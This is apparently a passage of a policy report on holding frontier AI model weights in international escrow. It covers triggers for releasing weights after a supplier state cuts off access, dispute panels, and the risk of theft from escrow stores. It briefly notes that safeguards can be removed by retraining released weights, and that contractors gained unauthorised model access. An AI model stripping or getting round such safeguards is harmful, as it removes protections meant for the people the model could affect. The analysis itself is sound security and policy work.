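A safety recall that applies to all users is probably the hardest case. If the recall is genuine, the model is dangerous and this is the worst time to release its weights. But if the agreement exempts recalls, the supplier state will describe every cut-off as one. In its statement on the June order, Anthropic wrote of "recalling a commercial model". One test is whether the supplier state gives up the model too. Shutting out its own companies and agencies would hurt that state, so the agreement could exempt such a recall for, say, 60 days with less risk of abuse. The exemption would end as soon as any domestic user got the model back. The test would fail if an intelligence agency used the model secretly,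 because the custodian could not see this.

A beneficiary may also cause the cut-off itself, by failing to pay or by using the model to attack another country's networks. An outage test doesn't distinguish these cases from a cut-off the beneficiary did nothing to cause. The .nowruz service, for example, apparently went down because its registry had not paid the company that ran its computers. Rewarding a misbehaving state with a permanent copy would be absurd, but an exception for misconduct gives others a reason to make false accusations, as the fuel bank's safeguards conditions do.

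Payment is easy to secure in advance, because the beneficiary can leave a year's fees with the custodian. If an account is misused, the agreement could let the developer suspend that account at once but require it to keep serving everyone else. Cutting off a beneficiary country's hospitals would then trigger release of the weights, even if the country's army had misused the model.

### Four rules applied to June 2026

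The cut-off of Fable 5 shows how much depends on the wording of a release trigger. Suppose a beneficiary state was entitled to the model, the custodian already held the weights, and the state asked for them on 12 June, the day the order arrived.

| Rule | When it fires for Fable 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outage of seven days | 19 June | Release 12 days before access returns |
| Outage of 30 days | Never | Access returns after 19 days |
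| Order that discriminates against foreigners | 12 June, but disputed | Every customer has lost access |
| Panel with 30 days to rule | As late as 12 July | Ruling 11 days after access returns |

The seven-day rule is the only one that clearly releases the weights during the cut-off. The beneficiary would have used them for at most 12 days before service returned, and would then have kept them permanently. The United States would have called that a disproportionate response to a short interruption. But on 19 June, nobody outside the negotiations could have known the interruption would be short.

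The custodian would also have needed its own measurements. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) at first reported that Anthropic had restored Fable 5 around 18 or 19 June, just when the rule would have taken effect. The site later corrected this, because Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on 22 June. Even accurate reports can be too imprecise to time a trigger. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) rounded 19 days down to two weeks, which would fall short of a 15-day trigger.

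The 30-day rule avoids an unnecessary release but gives no help at any point during the episode. The result might have been different for Mythos 5, because any foreign partner entitled to that model and still waiting on 12 July would have met the rule's condition.

The rule against discriminatory orders is the fastest trigger, but the two sides would have read it differently. The beneficiary would have cited the order's text, which applied to foreign nationals, while the United States would have cited its effect, since Anthropic had disabled the model for Americans too. The treaty could settle this by specifying whether text or effect counts. A rule based on text would have been triggered on 12 June, while one based on effect would never have been triggered for Fable 5, but arguably would have been for Mythos 5 on 26 June, when approved American organisations regained access and foreign partners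 did not.

If the panel used its full 30 days, it would report on a cut-off that was already over. The panel might still find that the trigger had occurred, and the treaty would have to say whether the custodian should release the weights. Releasing them would punish the supplier state for restoring access, but refusing would let that state cut off access for any period shorter than the panel's deadline.

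### Automatic or adjudicated release

An automatic trigger fires when a measurement passes a threshold. An adjudicated one waits for people to decide.

| | Automatic trigger | Adjudicated trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days, fixed in advance | Weeks or months, and deadlines can slip |
| Manipulation | Faking the measurement or staying just below the threshold | Hiding evidence, delaying or threatening the panel |
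| Deterrence | Strong for any cut-off that passes the threshold | Depends on the panel's speed and nerve |
| Accidental release | More likely | Less likely |

The two-step game roughly illustrates the trade-off between speed and certainty. If the weights are released with probability *q*, and by then retain a fraction *v* of their original value, the escrow deters a cut-off only when *qv* is above one half.

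Suppose, as before, that a model loses half its value every six months. A panel that is 60 per cent likely to order a justified release has to finish within about 48 days, when *v* will have fallen to 0.83. A panel that is 90 per cent likely to order it can take about five months. A guaranteed release after 30 days deters better (*qv* = 0.89) than a 60 per cent chance of release after a week (*qv* = 0.58).

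That favours automatic rules, with one large exception. A 30-day rule does not deter a 29-day cut-off, and a supplier state could restore access for a day and start again. Counting total downtime, as ICANN does, would prevent that day of access from resetting the count. If a release requires seven consecutive days of downtime, a supplier could switch the model off for six days out of every seven and never trigger one. If it requires seven days of downtime in any 30, the same pattern triggers a release on the eighth day.

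The risk of accidental release is the main argument for involving people. A custodian may serve many states for a long time, and a single mistake could mean losing control of the weights. If each of 20 beneficiaries has a one per cent chance of a false trigger in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one over ten years is 87 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Even at a tenth of that rate, it is 18 per cent. Requiring both a measured outage and a published order would make false triggers less likely, but the supplier state could then prevent release by never publishing an order.

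### Release in stages

ICANN can act quickly partly because its emergency measure is reversible. ICANN's *Registry Transition Processes* separates a temporary move to an emergency operator from a permanent transfer to a successor. The emergency operator runs only the critical functions, not extras such as web hosting. Atgron fought the termination of its contract for almost three years, in mediation and then arbitration, while Nominet, the emergency operator, kept the .wed names working. ICANN has also practised the procedure on .doosan, a domain ending that a Korean conglomerate had abandoned, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN tests emergency registry with dead dot-brand*.

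A weight escrow could divide its release in a similar way. After a cut-off, the custodian might act on this timetable:

1. After 17 hours, a tenth of a seven-day threshold, it contacts both governments and starts loading the model onto its own chips.
2. After three days, it opens a limited service for hospitals, power companies and emergency agencies named in advance.
3. After seven days, it sends the beneficiary an encrypted copy of the weights without the key.
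4. After 45 days, it hands over the key, unless access has returned or a panel has found that no trigger occurred.

The limited service would have opened on 15 June 2026, and the encrypted copy would have gone out on 19 June. On 1 July the custodian would have closed the service and kept the key. The most important users would have lost the model for three days instead of 19, and the United States would have kept control of the weights. A mistake in the first two stages would do little harm, so automatic measurements could trigger them, and the panel would have six weeks to consider the irreversible step.

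The custodian would need a much larger organisation to run the service than to maintain a vault, and connecting it to outside users would give thieves more opportunities. If the panel could block the last step too easily, that would weaken deterrence. After 45 days the model keeps about 84 per cent of its value, so the chance of release would have to be at least 59 per cent. The limited service would reduce the supplier state's leverage before then, but only for the users it covered.

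Temporary arrangements can also last much longer than planned. ICANN's *FAQ About Emergency Back-end Registry Operators (EBERO)* gives 12 months as the preferred limit, but Nominet was still running .wed more than six years after taking it over. A supplier state might be content with an endless temporary service, because it could pressure the custodian later. The treaty should therefore require the key to be released automatically on day 45 if the panel has not ruled by then.

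## Settling disputes over whether a trigger has occurred

A custodian cannot take back weights it has released by mistake. If it wrongly refuses a release, it can still hand the weights over later, but by then the beneficiary may have gone months without the model and the weights may be out of date. Whoever rules on a disputed trigger therefore needs to know how sure they must be before ordering a release and how long they have to decide.

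### How much proof a release needs

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence available, that the trigger has really occurred. Let *F* be the cost of a wrongful release and *M* the cost of a wrongful refusal. If a panel orders a release, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it refuses, the expected cost is *pM*. Releasing is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to:

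*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a wrongful release is nine times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, *p* must exceed 0.9, but it only needs to exceed 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally harmful.

The idea comes from criminal law. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* sets out the scholar John Kaplan's argument that courts should choose verdicts by expected utility. More than half a century later, according to *Re-thinking the criminal standard of proof*, legal scholars still disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is, and even about the right equations. Governments would disagree more. A supplier state that feared attacks on its power grid might set *F* at 99 times *M*, which gives a threshold of 0.99. The treaty should specify the threshold, because a panel that had to estimate *F* and *M* would be making a political decision.

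A very high threshold would also weaken deterrence, which the formula does not include. Suppose the evidence reaches 90 per cent certainty after only four in ten real cut-offs. The chance of release is then 40 per cent, and in the two-step game the supplier state cuts access whenever that chance is below one half.

Releasing in stages eases the problem, because it makes the early mistakes cheaper. The cost ratios below are illustrative.

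| Step | Cost of a wrongful release | Proof needed |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian runs the model for hospitals and power companies | A quarter of *M* | 20 per cent |
| Beneficiary runs the weights on chips that prevent copying | Three times *M* | 75 per cent |
| Beneficiary gets the weights with no restrictions | Nine times *M* | 90 per cent |

A wrongful refusal does more harm the longer it lasts. If the panel can reconsider in a month, the beneficiary loses a month of service rather than the whole model. This is another reason to withhold the key until the panel decides.

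### How fast the existing forums are

The June 2026 cut-off is a useful yardstick because the US government lifted its controls after 18 days (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

| Forum | Time limit | If the beneficiary had applied on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency arbitrator | About 17 days | Order by 29 June |
| Highly expedited arbitration | Three months from the first case conference | Award in September at the earliest |
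| Standing panel of experts | Whatever the treaty sets | Depends on the treaty |
| International Court of Justice, provisional measures | None | Order possible in June, but not certain |
| WTO panel | Nine months at most, widely missed | Report in 2027 or later |

Emergency arbitration comes from commercial law. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation, appoints an emergency arbitrator for parties who cannot wait for a full tribunal, normally within two days under *Appendix V* of its 2021 rules. The arbitrator has 15 days from receiving the file to make an order, though this limit can be extended (Mondaq, 2021). The parties promise to obey the order, but the full tribunal may revisit it later (International Chamber of Commerce, *Emergency Arbitrator*). The Chamber's *2026 Arbitration Rules 2014 Mediation Rules* (2026) add the three-month procedure, which applies only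 if both sides agree.

Seventeen days is fast enough to be useful, but the 2021 rules exclude arbitration agreements that arise from a treaty, so states would have to copy the procedure into their own treaty or base the escrow on a contract. They should also have the arbitrator direct the order to the custodian rather than the developer, because a developer ordered to restore service would break American law by obeying.

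A standing panel would save the time needed to appoint members for each dispute. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a council of experts that would decide when states could relax a treaty limiting AI training. Finke expects governments to reject the council's view if they weigh the risks differently, and finds that the conditions closest to the real danger are usually the hardest to verify. An escrow panel would have an easier task if its treaty required it to decide only whether named users had lost a service.

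Vague trigger wording could leave a dispute open for decades. Finke notes that several arms treaties let a state withdraw after "extraordinary events", and the withdrawing state judges for itself what those are. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise it.

The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures to protect a state's rights until it decides the case. In March 1999 it took about a day to order the United States not to execute Walter LaGrand, a German citizen. Arizona executed him anyway. The court later ruled that such orders are binding, but when it issued one against Russia in March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine applied, Russia also ignored it.

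Iran's 2018 case is closer to an AI cut-off. Iran asked the court to suspend renewed American sanctions, and 79 days later the judges ordered the United States to let through medicine, food and aircraft safety parts. The same day, the United States announced that it would end the treaty the case was based on. A weight escrow would partly avoid this weakness, because the custodian could act on the court's order without the supplier's help. But only states can be parties to a case before the court, and each must have consented to its jurisdiction.

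World Trade Organization (WTO) panels are far too slow to settle disputes over release triggers. Ukraine asked Russia for consultations over blocked transit routes on 14 September 2016, and the WTO set up a panel the following March, according to *Russia*, a case page from the US trade representative's office. The panel reported on 5 April 2019, according to *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, about two years and seven months after Ukraine's request.

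### The national security exception

That case produced the first WTO ruling on who decides whether a state's security reasons are genuine, a question that would also arise in an escrow. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials or to arms and military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

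Russia argued that each state judges all of this for itself, and the United States, which was not a party to the case, agreed that a panel could not review it. The panel rejected this view and held that a panel decides objectively whether one of the three situations exists. The state defines its own security interests but must do so in good faith, and its measures must be plausibly connected to those interests. If they are, the state alone decides whether the measures are necessary. The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state has to explain what it is protecting.

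Russia won under this test, since its relations with Ukraine plainly amounted to an emergency. The panel also looked at how the clause was drafted in 1947. Some American negotiators had wanted complete freedom to invoke security, but their delegation voted for a version that left part of the clause open to review. A member of the delegation told the conference that too wide an exception "would permit anything under the sun".

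The United States lost a later case, over the steel and aluminium tariffs that President Trump imposed in 2018. The panel found that the tariffs were not imposed during a war or similar emergency (WTO, 2022). The US government rejected the ruling the same day, and its trade spokesman said it would keep the tariffs and not leave decisions about its security to the WTO (USTR, 2022).

The United States then appealed. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* describes its position that panels may not question any action a member considers necessary for its security. The appeal went to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocks new appointments. The panel had worked from January 2019 to December 2022, but its report never took effect, as 小林 (2024) explains in *United States — Certain Measures on Steel and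 Aluminium Products*.

In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026), the United States asked WTO members to formally adopt its reading. An adjudicator would then only "note the invocation" of security and not review it. The General Council made no concrete decisions on reform at its October meeting, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

A clause like that would make a weight escrow useless, because the supplier state could defeat any claim by citing security. The United States has itself suggested a better model. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes an American paper from December 2024 that proposed letting a state hurt by a security measure bring a "non-violation" claim. Nobody would rule on whether the measure was justified, but the injured state could get some trade benefit in return.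 It is unclear whether the Trump administration still supports this.

An escrow treaty could work the same way. The supplier state could still cut access for any security reason, but it would have agreed that doing so releases the weights. The panel would only have to decide whether access had stopped, so it would not need to see any intelligence. This arrangement suits cases where a state cuts access to gain leverage. A government that cut access because it feared the model would find release unacceptable, so the treaty would probably still need the short exemption for recalls that also apply to domestic users.

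### Acting first and arguing later

Banks solved a similar problem with the on-demand guarantee. A foreign customer who hires a builder may ask for a guarantee that a bank will pay, say, ten per cent of the contract price if the builder fails to perform. To claim the money, the customer only has to present the document the guarantee requires, often a signed statement that the builder is in breach. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's standard rules, the bank has five business days to check the document, and it does not investigate the building work. If the claim was unjustified, the builder sues to get the money back.

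English courts require banks to honour demand guarantees even when the claim looks unfair. In *Edward Owen v Barclays* (1977), an English firm had agreed to supply glasshouses to customers in Libya. The firm stopped work because the customers never provided the letter of credit in the agreed form, but the customers still claimed on the guarantee. The Court of Appeal held that the bank had to pay. A bank can refuse only if it knows of clear fraud, and suspicion isn't enough.

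A guarantee gives the claimant the benefit of the doubt, which works because a court can order repayment. A software escrow generally favors the supplier, who can delay a release with a counter-notice. For weights, the guarantee's approach would suit only the limited service run by the custodian. The beneficiary would present the custodian's outage log and a signed declaration, and the custodian would open the service that day unless there was clear proof of fraud, such as proof that the beneficiary had cut its own connection.

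### A binding decision in 28 days

British construction law offers a model for the later, riskier step. Builders used to go bankrupt while waiting for courts to decide whether a customer owed them money. Since 1998, under the Housing Grants, Construction and Regeneration Act 1996, either party to most construction contracts can refer a dispute to an adjudicator at any time. The contract must provide for the adjudicator's appointment and the referral within seven days. The adjudicator then has 28 days to decide, or up to 42 if the party that referred the dispute agrees. The losing party must comply at once but can later reopen the dispute in court or arbitration.

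Judges enforce adjudicators' decisions even when they contain mistakes. In *Bouygues v Dahl-Jensen* in 2000, an adjudicator made an obvious error and decided that Bouygues owed money when it was in fact owed money. The Court of Appeal held that the decision was still valid because the adjudicator had answered the right question, even if wrongly. But the court suspended the payment because Dahl-Jensen was insolvent and Bouygues might never have recovered the money.

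Nobody can return weights once they are released, so they always present the difficulty that the court saw in Dahl-Jensen's insolvency. An escrow could still use the timetable. Under the staged release described earlier, a claim would start once the outage had lasted seven days. Appointment would take up to seven more days and the decision up to 28, so the process would end by day 42, three days before the custodian was due to hand over the key. Only the beneficiary should be able to extend the time, because it is the party harmed by delay.

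The parties could argue about compensation afterwards, but the decision about the key would be final in practice, so the adjudicator should apply the 90 per cent standard to it. If the adjudicator missed the deadline, the key would still be released on day 45, so neither government should be able to cause a delay by withdrawing its panel member.

### Evidence and secret grounds

The custodian's measurements should be the main evidence, because neither government controls them. The developer's logs would help to show why the service stopped, but the supplier state might forbid the developer's staff to testify. Customers, and engineers from neutral countries, could provide some of the missing evidence. The panel should be able to hear anyone, including the developer's former employees, and the supplier state should promise not to punish them for giving evidence.

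The panel also needs a rule for missing evidence. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania knew about mines that had damaged British warships in its waters. Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory, so the court let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. A beneficiary without access to the developer's offices should have similar freedom to rely on such evidence.

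If the treaty exempted genuine safety recalls, someone would have to test the supplier state's reasons. When the order arrived in June 2026, even Anthropic had only verbal evidence of those reasons.

The technical part of such a claim is fairly easy to check in private. As Anthropic understood it, the reported technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Two or three security engineers with clearance from both governments could have tried the same request on Fable 5 and a few rival models within days. They could then have told the panel only whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

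Disputes are harder to settle when the evidence is secret intelligence about a foreign spy or a planned attack. In some immigration and terrorism cases, Britain uses special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and challenge it on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it. They generally cannot discuss the case with that person after seeing the material, so they may miss an innocent explanation. A supplier state might also refuse to show its intelligence to any foreigner.

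In 2013 the EU's top court ruled in a case brought by Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen. It held that authorities may withhold evidence for security reasons, but the judges must then decide on what they have been shown. Under that rule, a supplier state could keep evidence secret but could not rely on it to win the dispute. The WTO panel in the Russian transit case was more lenient. Russia described the emergency only as a "hypothetical question", and the panel accepted this because the conflict was widely known. A panel could not rely on public knowledge in the same way if the dispute concerned a secret weakness in an AI model.

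### When one side refuses to appoint anyone

A state that expects to lose can try to prevent the panel from forming. After the Second World War, peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania provided for three-member commissions to settle disputes. Each side would choose one member, and the UN Secretary-General would choose the third if they could not agree on one. The three governments refused to choose their members. In 1950 the International Court of Justice advised that the Secretary-General could not appoint the third member, because the treaties gave him that power only after both sides had chosen theirs.

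Modern treaties usually name someone who can fill any empty seat on a tribunal, but that person may also delay. The Indus Waters Treaty between India and Pakistan gives the World Bank a role in appointing experts and arbitrators. In 2016 Pakistan asked for arbitration over two Indian dams, and India asked for a neutral expert. The bank paused both requests that December and did not make the appointments until October 2022.

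When appointments need everyone's consent, a single member can block them, as the United States has done at the WTO. On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the organisation start filling vacancies on the Appellate Body, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs.

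The parties to an escrow treaty should therefore appoint the panel before any weights are deposited. Members could serve staggered terms and stay until a successor took over, with substitutes named in advance. If a member resigned during a case, the others should be able to finish it. The Claims Tribunal in The Hague, with its government appointees and neutral members, is a reasonable model for the panel's balance, but a panel with an odd number of members, all neutral, would probably be quicker.

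### After a wrongful release

A later tribunal may find that the beneficiary lied or that the panel made a mistake. It could order the beneficiary to delete the weights, but no inspector could prove that every copy was gone, so the remedy would have to be mainly money and the loss of future rights.

Before receiving the key, the beneficiary could provide an on-demand guarantee, payable to the developer if the tribunal found the release wrongful. To deter false claims, the guarantee must exceed the value of the weights to a cheat, because the tribunal might not expose the lie. If the weights are worth $400 million to a dishonest state and the tribunal would expose the lie 80 per cent of the time, the guarantee must exceed $500 million (400 / 0.8). Many beneficiaries could not afford that. The members could share the cost, but a state that cheated would then lose only part of the money.

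Compensation also reduces the proof needed for a release. If half of *F* is commercial loss and the guarantee covers all of it, *F* falls from 9 times *M* to 4.5 times *M*, and the threshold falls from 90 to about 82 per cent. The other half might be harm from a cyberattack that used the model, which money would compensate poorly.

Excluding a dishonest state from future deposits would be easier to arrange and might deter dishonesty nearly as well, since the stolen model would soon be outdated. A beneficiary that made an honest mistake should probably remain eligible for future deposits and pay a fair licence fee. Otherwise states with good claims would be afraid to make them, and the supplier state would have a reason to challenge every release in the hope of ending its obligations.

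## Theft of weights from an escrow store

A state that steals weights from an escrow store doesn't have to prove to anyone that it has been cut off. It can also keep the weights permanently, because no inspector could find and delete every copy. A custodian would therefore have to keep foreign intelligence services out for years, and according to Anthropic, no leading AI company can yet do that reliably.

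### Why spies would want the store

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, explains why the weights are the best thing to steal from an AI company. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights avoids that expense and needs only chips to run the model and a description of its design, which the thief might work out from the weights. Stealing an escrow deposit would make even that step unnecessary, because a usable deposit includes the design, along with the software and instructions.

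If several developers used the same store, one break-in could yield all their models. An intelligence service might therefore use its best methods against a shared store, even if it would not risk them for one company's model. Members of the escrow might also try to steal the weights, since each wants them and may not want to wait for a panel to approve their release.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Both models apparently leaked through people who had received them legitimately, and an escrow would increase the number of people with legitimate access.

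Spies also try to get jobs at AI labs. Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The company has recruited from the American intelligence services for jobs monitoring its own staff, and OpenAI has hired from the CIA.

Contractors are another weak point. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few people at outside data-labelling firms had used a flaw to gain unauthorised access to models, including Mythos Preview, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. They took no weights, but the access had stayed open for several weeks.

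A custodian with 30 employees could not match the companies' security departments. It could ask the host state's security service to vet staff and look for spies. But an agreement like Estonia's with Luxembourg keeps the host's officials out of the building, and inviting them in would give the host a way to interfere.

### Five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and described the level of security needed against each group. Companies and governments now commonly use these levels.

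| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

Levels 4 and 5 differ mainly in how high a priority the target is for a state attacker. A store with several frontier models would presumably be a top priority, so it might need level 5 even if each model alone needed only level 4. Engineers are still working out what level 5 requires. A first version of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable state attackers.

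In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protection for the weights of Claude Opus 4, aimed at non-state attackers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further and recommends roughly level 4 across the industry for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. But the company says it cannot commit to this alone, because rivals with weaker protection might pull ahead.

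In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to finish a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of some more ambitious research projects by four and a half months to concentrate on that list.

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact rating, but Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using unknown software flaws, were "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

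Government security is harder to assess because governments keep details of their defences secret, but their record is mixed at best. Hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) began to appear online in 2016, and the next year WikiLeaks published a large collection that an employee had taken from the CIA. Moving the weights to a government vault would not by itself prevent theft.

### Guarding a copy that nobody uses

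An escrowed copy is probably much easier to guard day to day than the developer's own, because a custodian has no customers or researchers to serve. The custodian can keep an encrypted copy on drives in a locked room with no network connection, and require two people to open the door. Most commercial models, by contrast, have to answer requests over the internet at all hours, and RAND notes that this limits how far a company can isolate them. Anthropic doubts that isolated networks are feasible for its own work in the next year or two.

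The custodian has to open even an isolated store regularly. If three developers each deposit four new models a year, and each deposit involves a delivery, a test and a rehearsal, the store handles 36 such events a year, or about one every ten days. Each event brings in people and equipment, and each delivery may need an export licence. Isolation alone is not enough to protect the store. By 2010, the Stuxnet worm had damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant, although their control computers had no internet connection. Getting a terabyte out of a building is harder than getting a small program in, but an isolated system is most vulnerable to both when people bring in equipment.

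The custodian's engineers could do some of the testing at the developer's site, watch the developer encrypt the model and take away only the encrypted copy. A hash of the encrypted file would later show whether anyone had changed it. But the developer would control the test machines and might fake the result.

If the custodian ran the model for hospitals during a cut-off, it would have to decrypt the weights and connect to the outside world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests capping how fast data can enter and leave a group of chips, so that they cannot join a large training run. A similar cap would slow a thief. Copying out a model of 1.4 terabytes through a connection limited to one megabit per second would take about 130 days. The same connection could carry about 125,000 characters of text a second, enough for many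 users. The cap would not stop an employee from walking out with a drive, so the store would also need guards and searches at the door.

Chips with built-in protection might also help by keeping the weights encrypted except inside the processor. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

### An illustrative sum

Nobody knows the real chance of theft, so these figures are invented. Suppose three stores each hold a complete copy of a model, and each has a 2 per cent chance of theft in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all three stay safe for a year is 0.98³, or 94.1 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is 5.9 per cent. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁵), compared with 9.6 per cent for a single store.

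The stores would probably not be independent, because they might buy the same locks, run the same encryption software or hire the same contractor. The table shows what happens if half of each store's 2 per cent risk of theft comes from a flaw that exposes all three at once. It also shows the effect of splitting the key, so that a thief has to rob two stores in the same year, before the custodians replace its parts.

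| What the thief needs | Independent stores: one year | Independent stores: five years | Half the risk shared: one year | Half the risk shared: five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one store | 5.9 per cent | 26 per cent | 3.9 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Any two stores | 0.1 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 1.0 per cent | 5.0 per cent |

When each custodian holds a complete copy, a flaw shared by their stores lowers the chance of a theft, because the break-ins tend to happen together and the thief needs only one. This benefit matters little if the flaw also makes each store easier to rob. With a split key, the shared flaw makes theft almost nine times as likely. A split key is still much safer than complete copies, but two custodians then have to act before a beneficiary gets anything, and timid custodians may not.

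An escrow store adds proportionally more to the total risk of theft when the developer's security is better. If a thief has a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, a store with a 2 per cent chance of theft raises the total to 11.8 per cent. If the developer cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the same store nearly triples the total, to about 3 per cent. A store that looks acceptable while developers are at level 3 could become the weakest point once they improve.

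### Lawful release as proliferation

A release that follows every rule also creates more copies of the weights that could be stolen. The June 2026 order applied to all foreign countries, so a similar order could entitle every member of an escrow to the model at once. If there were 20 members, and each guarded its copy as well as the stores in the calculation above, the chance of at least one theft in the first year would be 33 per cent. Many would guard it less well, since ministries are unlikely to do better than AI companies that struggle to reach level 3, although a few states have intelligence services that could help.

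The developer's safeguards might not last either. *Beyond the Binary* explains that anyone with the weights can cheaply and easily remove built-in safeguards by retraining the model. It also cites research showing that users can weaken them by accident, and that standard tests often miss the change. A health ministry that adapted the model to its own language could weaken the safeguards without noticing. Contract terms would be hard to enforce. Meta's licence forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

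Recipients would also have to stop outsiders from copying the model through its answers. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers that hid who was asking. A government that opened its released copy to thousands of hospitals and schools would need staff to watch for this.

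The members could reduce the number of copies by agreeing to run a released model in one or two joint data centres. Each would then depend on whichever members hosted the machines, which is the kind of dependence escrow is meant to end. Close allies might still find this an acceptable compromise.

### How much open models change the risk

A theft from the store would matter less if the thief could download something nearly as good. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that put open models five to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. By October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had almost caught up with Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index. Rivals can also learn a good deal by distillation, without stealing weights. On this view, the thief gets the model some months before a similar one would have become widely available.

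The opposing argument is that an average score hides the abilities that matter most. In the July 2026 tests, Kimi K3 was far behind the best closed models at breaking into computers. A thief who had a better hacking tool for a few months, free of the developer's monitoring, could do a lot of damage before defenders caught up.

A lead of a few months may also be worth more than it used to be. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. A thief could then use the stolen model to help build the next one, and the lead might grow instead of fading.

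Both sides are probably right about different models. Stealing a model hardly matters once an open release has matched it. A model well ahead in hacking or research is worth a major intelligence operation, and is also the one a beneficiary would most want in escrow. A treaty could set ordinary security for the first kind of model and something close to level 5 for the second. Until a custodian can provide that, the strongest models might have to stay out of the escrow, which would then cover less than its members hoped.

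### If the supplier state attacks the store

A supplier state only has to make the deposited copy useless before the custodian can release it. It doesn't need to recover the copy, because the developer still has the original. An armed raid would be an attack on the host state, so it seems unlikely if the host is friendly. Sabotage is more plausible because it is easier to deny.

Using more stores makes it harder for the supplier to destroy the escrowed weights, but increases the risk of theft. If the supplier has an even chance of destroying each store, independently, then using three stores instead of one cuts the chance of losing them all from 50 to 12.5 per cent. It also raises the five-year risk of theft in the calculation above from 9.6 to 26 per cent. Giving beneficiaries the encrypted files in advance helps, because the supplier would then have to find every copy of a short key. The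 custodians should also check the hash of each sealed file regularly, in case someone has damaged it.

Patell and Guest suggest that the holder of a forfeit escrow could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed the United States attacking an adversary. In a supply escrow, destroying the deposit would help only the supplier state, unless it kept the weights from a thief. The treaty could let a store destroy its copy if intruders were about to take it, provided that another store had just confirmed that its own copy was intact. The custodian might not know who the intruders were, so the rule should not depend on identifying them.

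### Who pays for a leak

Commercial escrow agents cap their liability far too low to cover the loss of a frontier model. A custodian with legal immunity might owe nothing unless its treaty made it liable. Insurance would help only partly, because Lloyd's of London has required its insurers since 2023 to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from standard cyber policies.

The members would probably have to cover the rest. Suppose a leak costs the developer $1 billion. At a 5.9 per cent yearly risk, a fair premium is $59 million a year, or about $3 million for each of 20 members. The total premium is more than the cost of running three stores at €10 million each. It covers only the developer's loss, but a cyberattack using the stolen model could also hurt people in countries that never joined.

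European law on nuclear accidents offers a possible model for compensating victims. Under the revised Paris and Brussels conventions, in force since 2022, the operator of a plant must cover at least the first €700 million of damage whether or not it was at fault, and governments bring the total to €1.5 billion. An escrow treaty could likewise set up a common fund to compensate victims whether or not the custodian had been careless.

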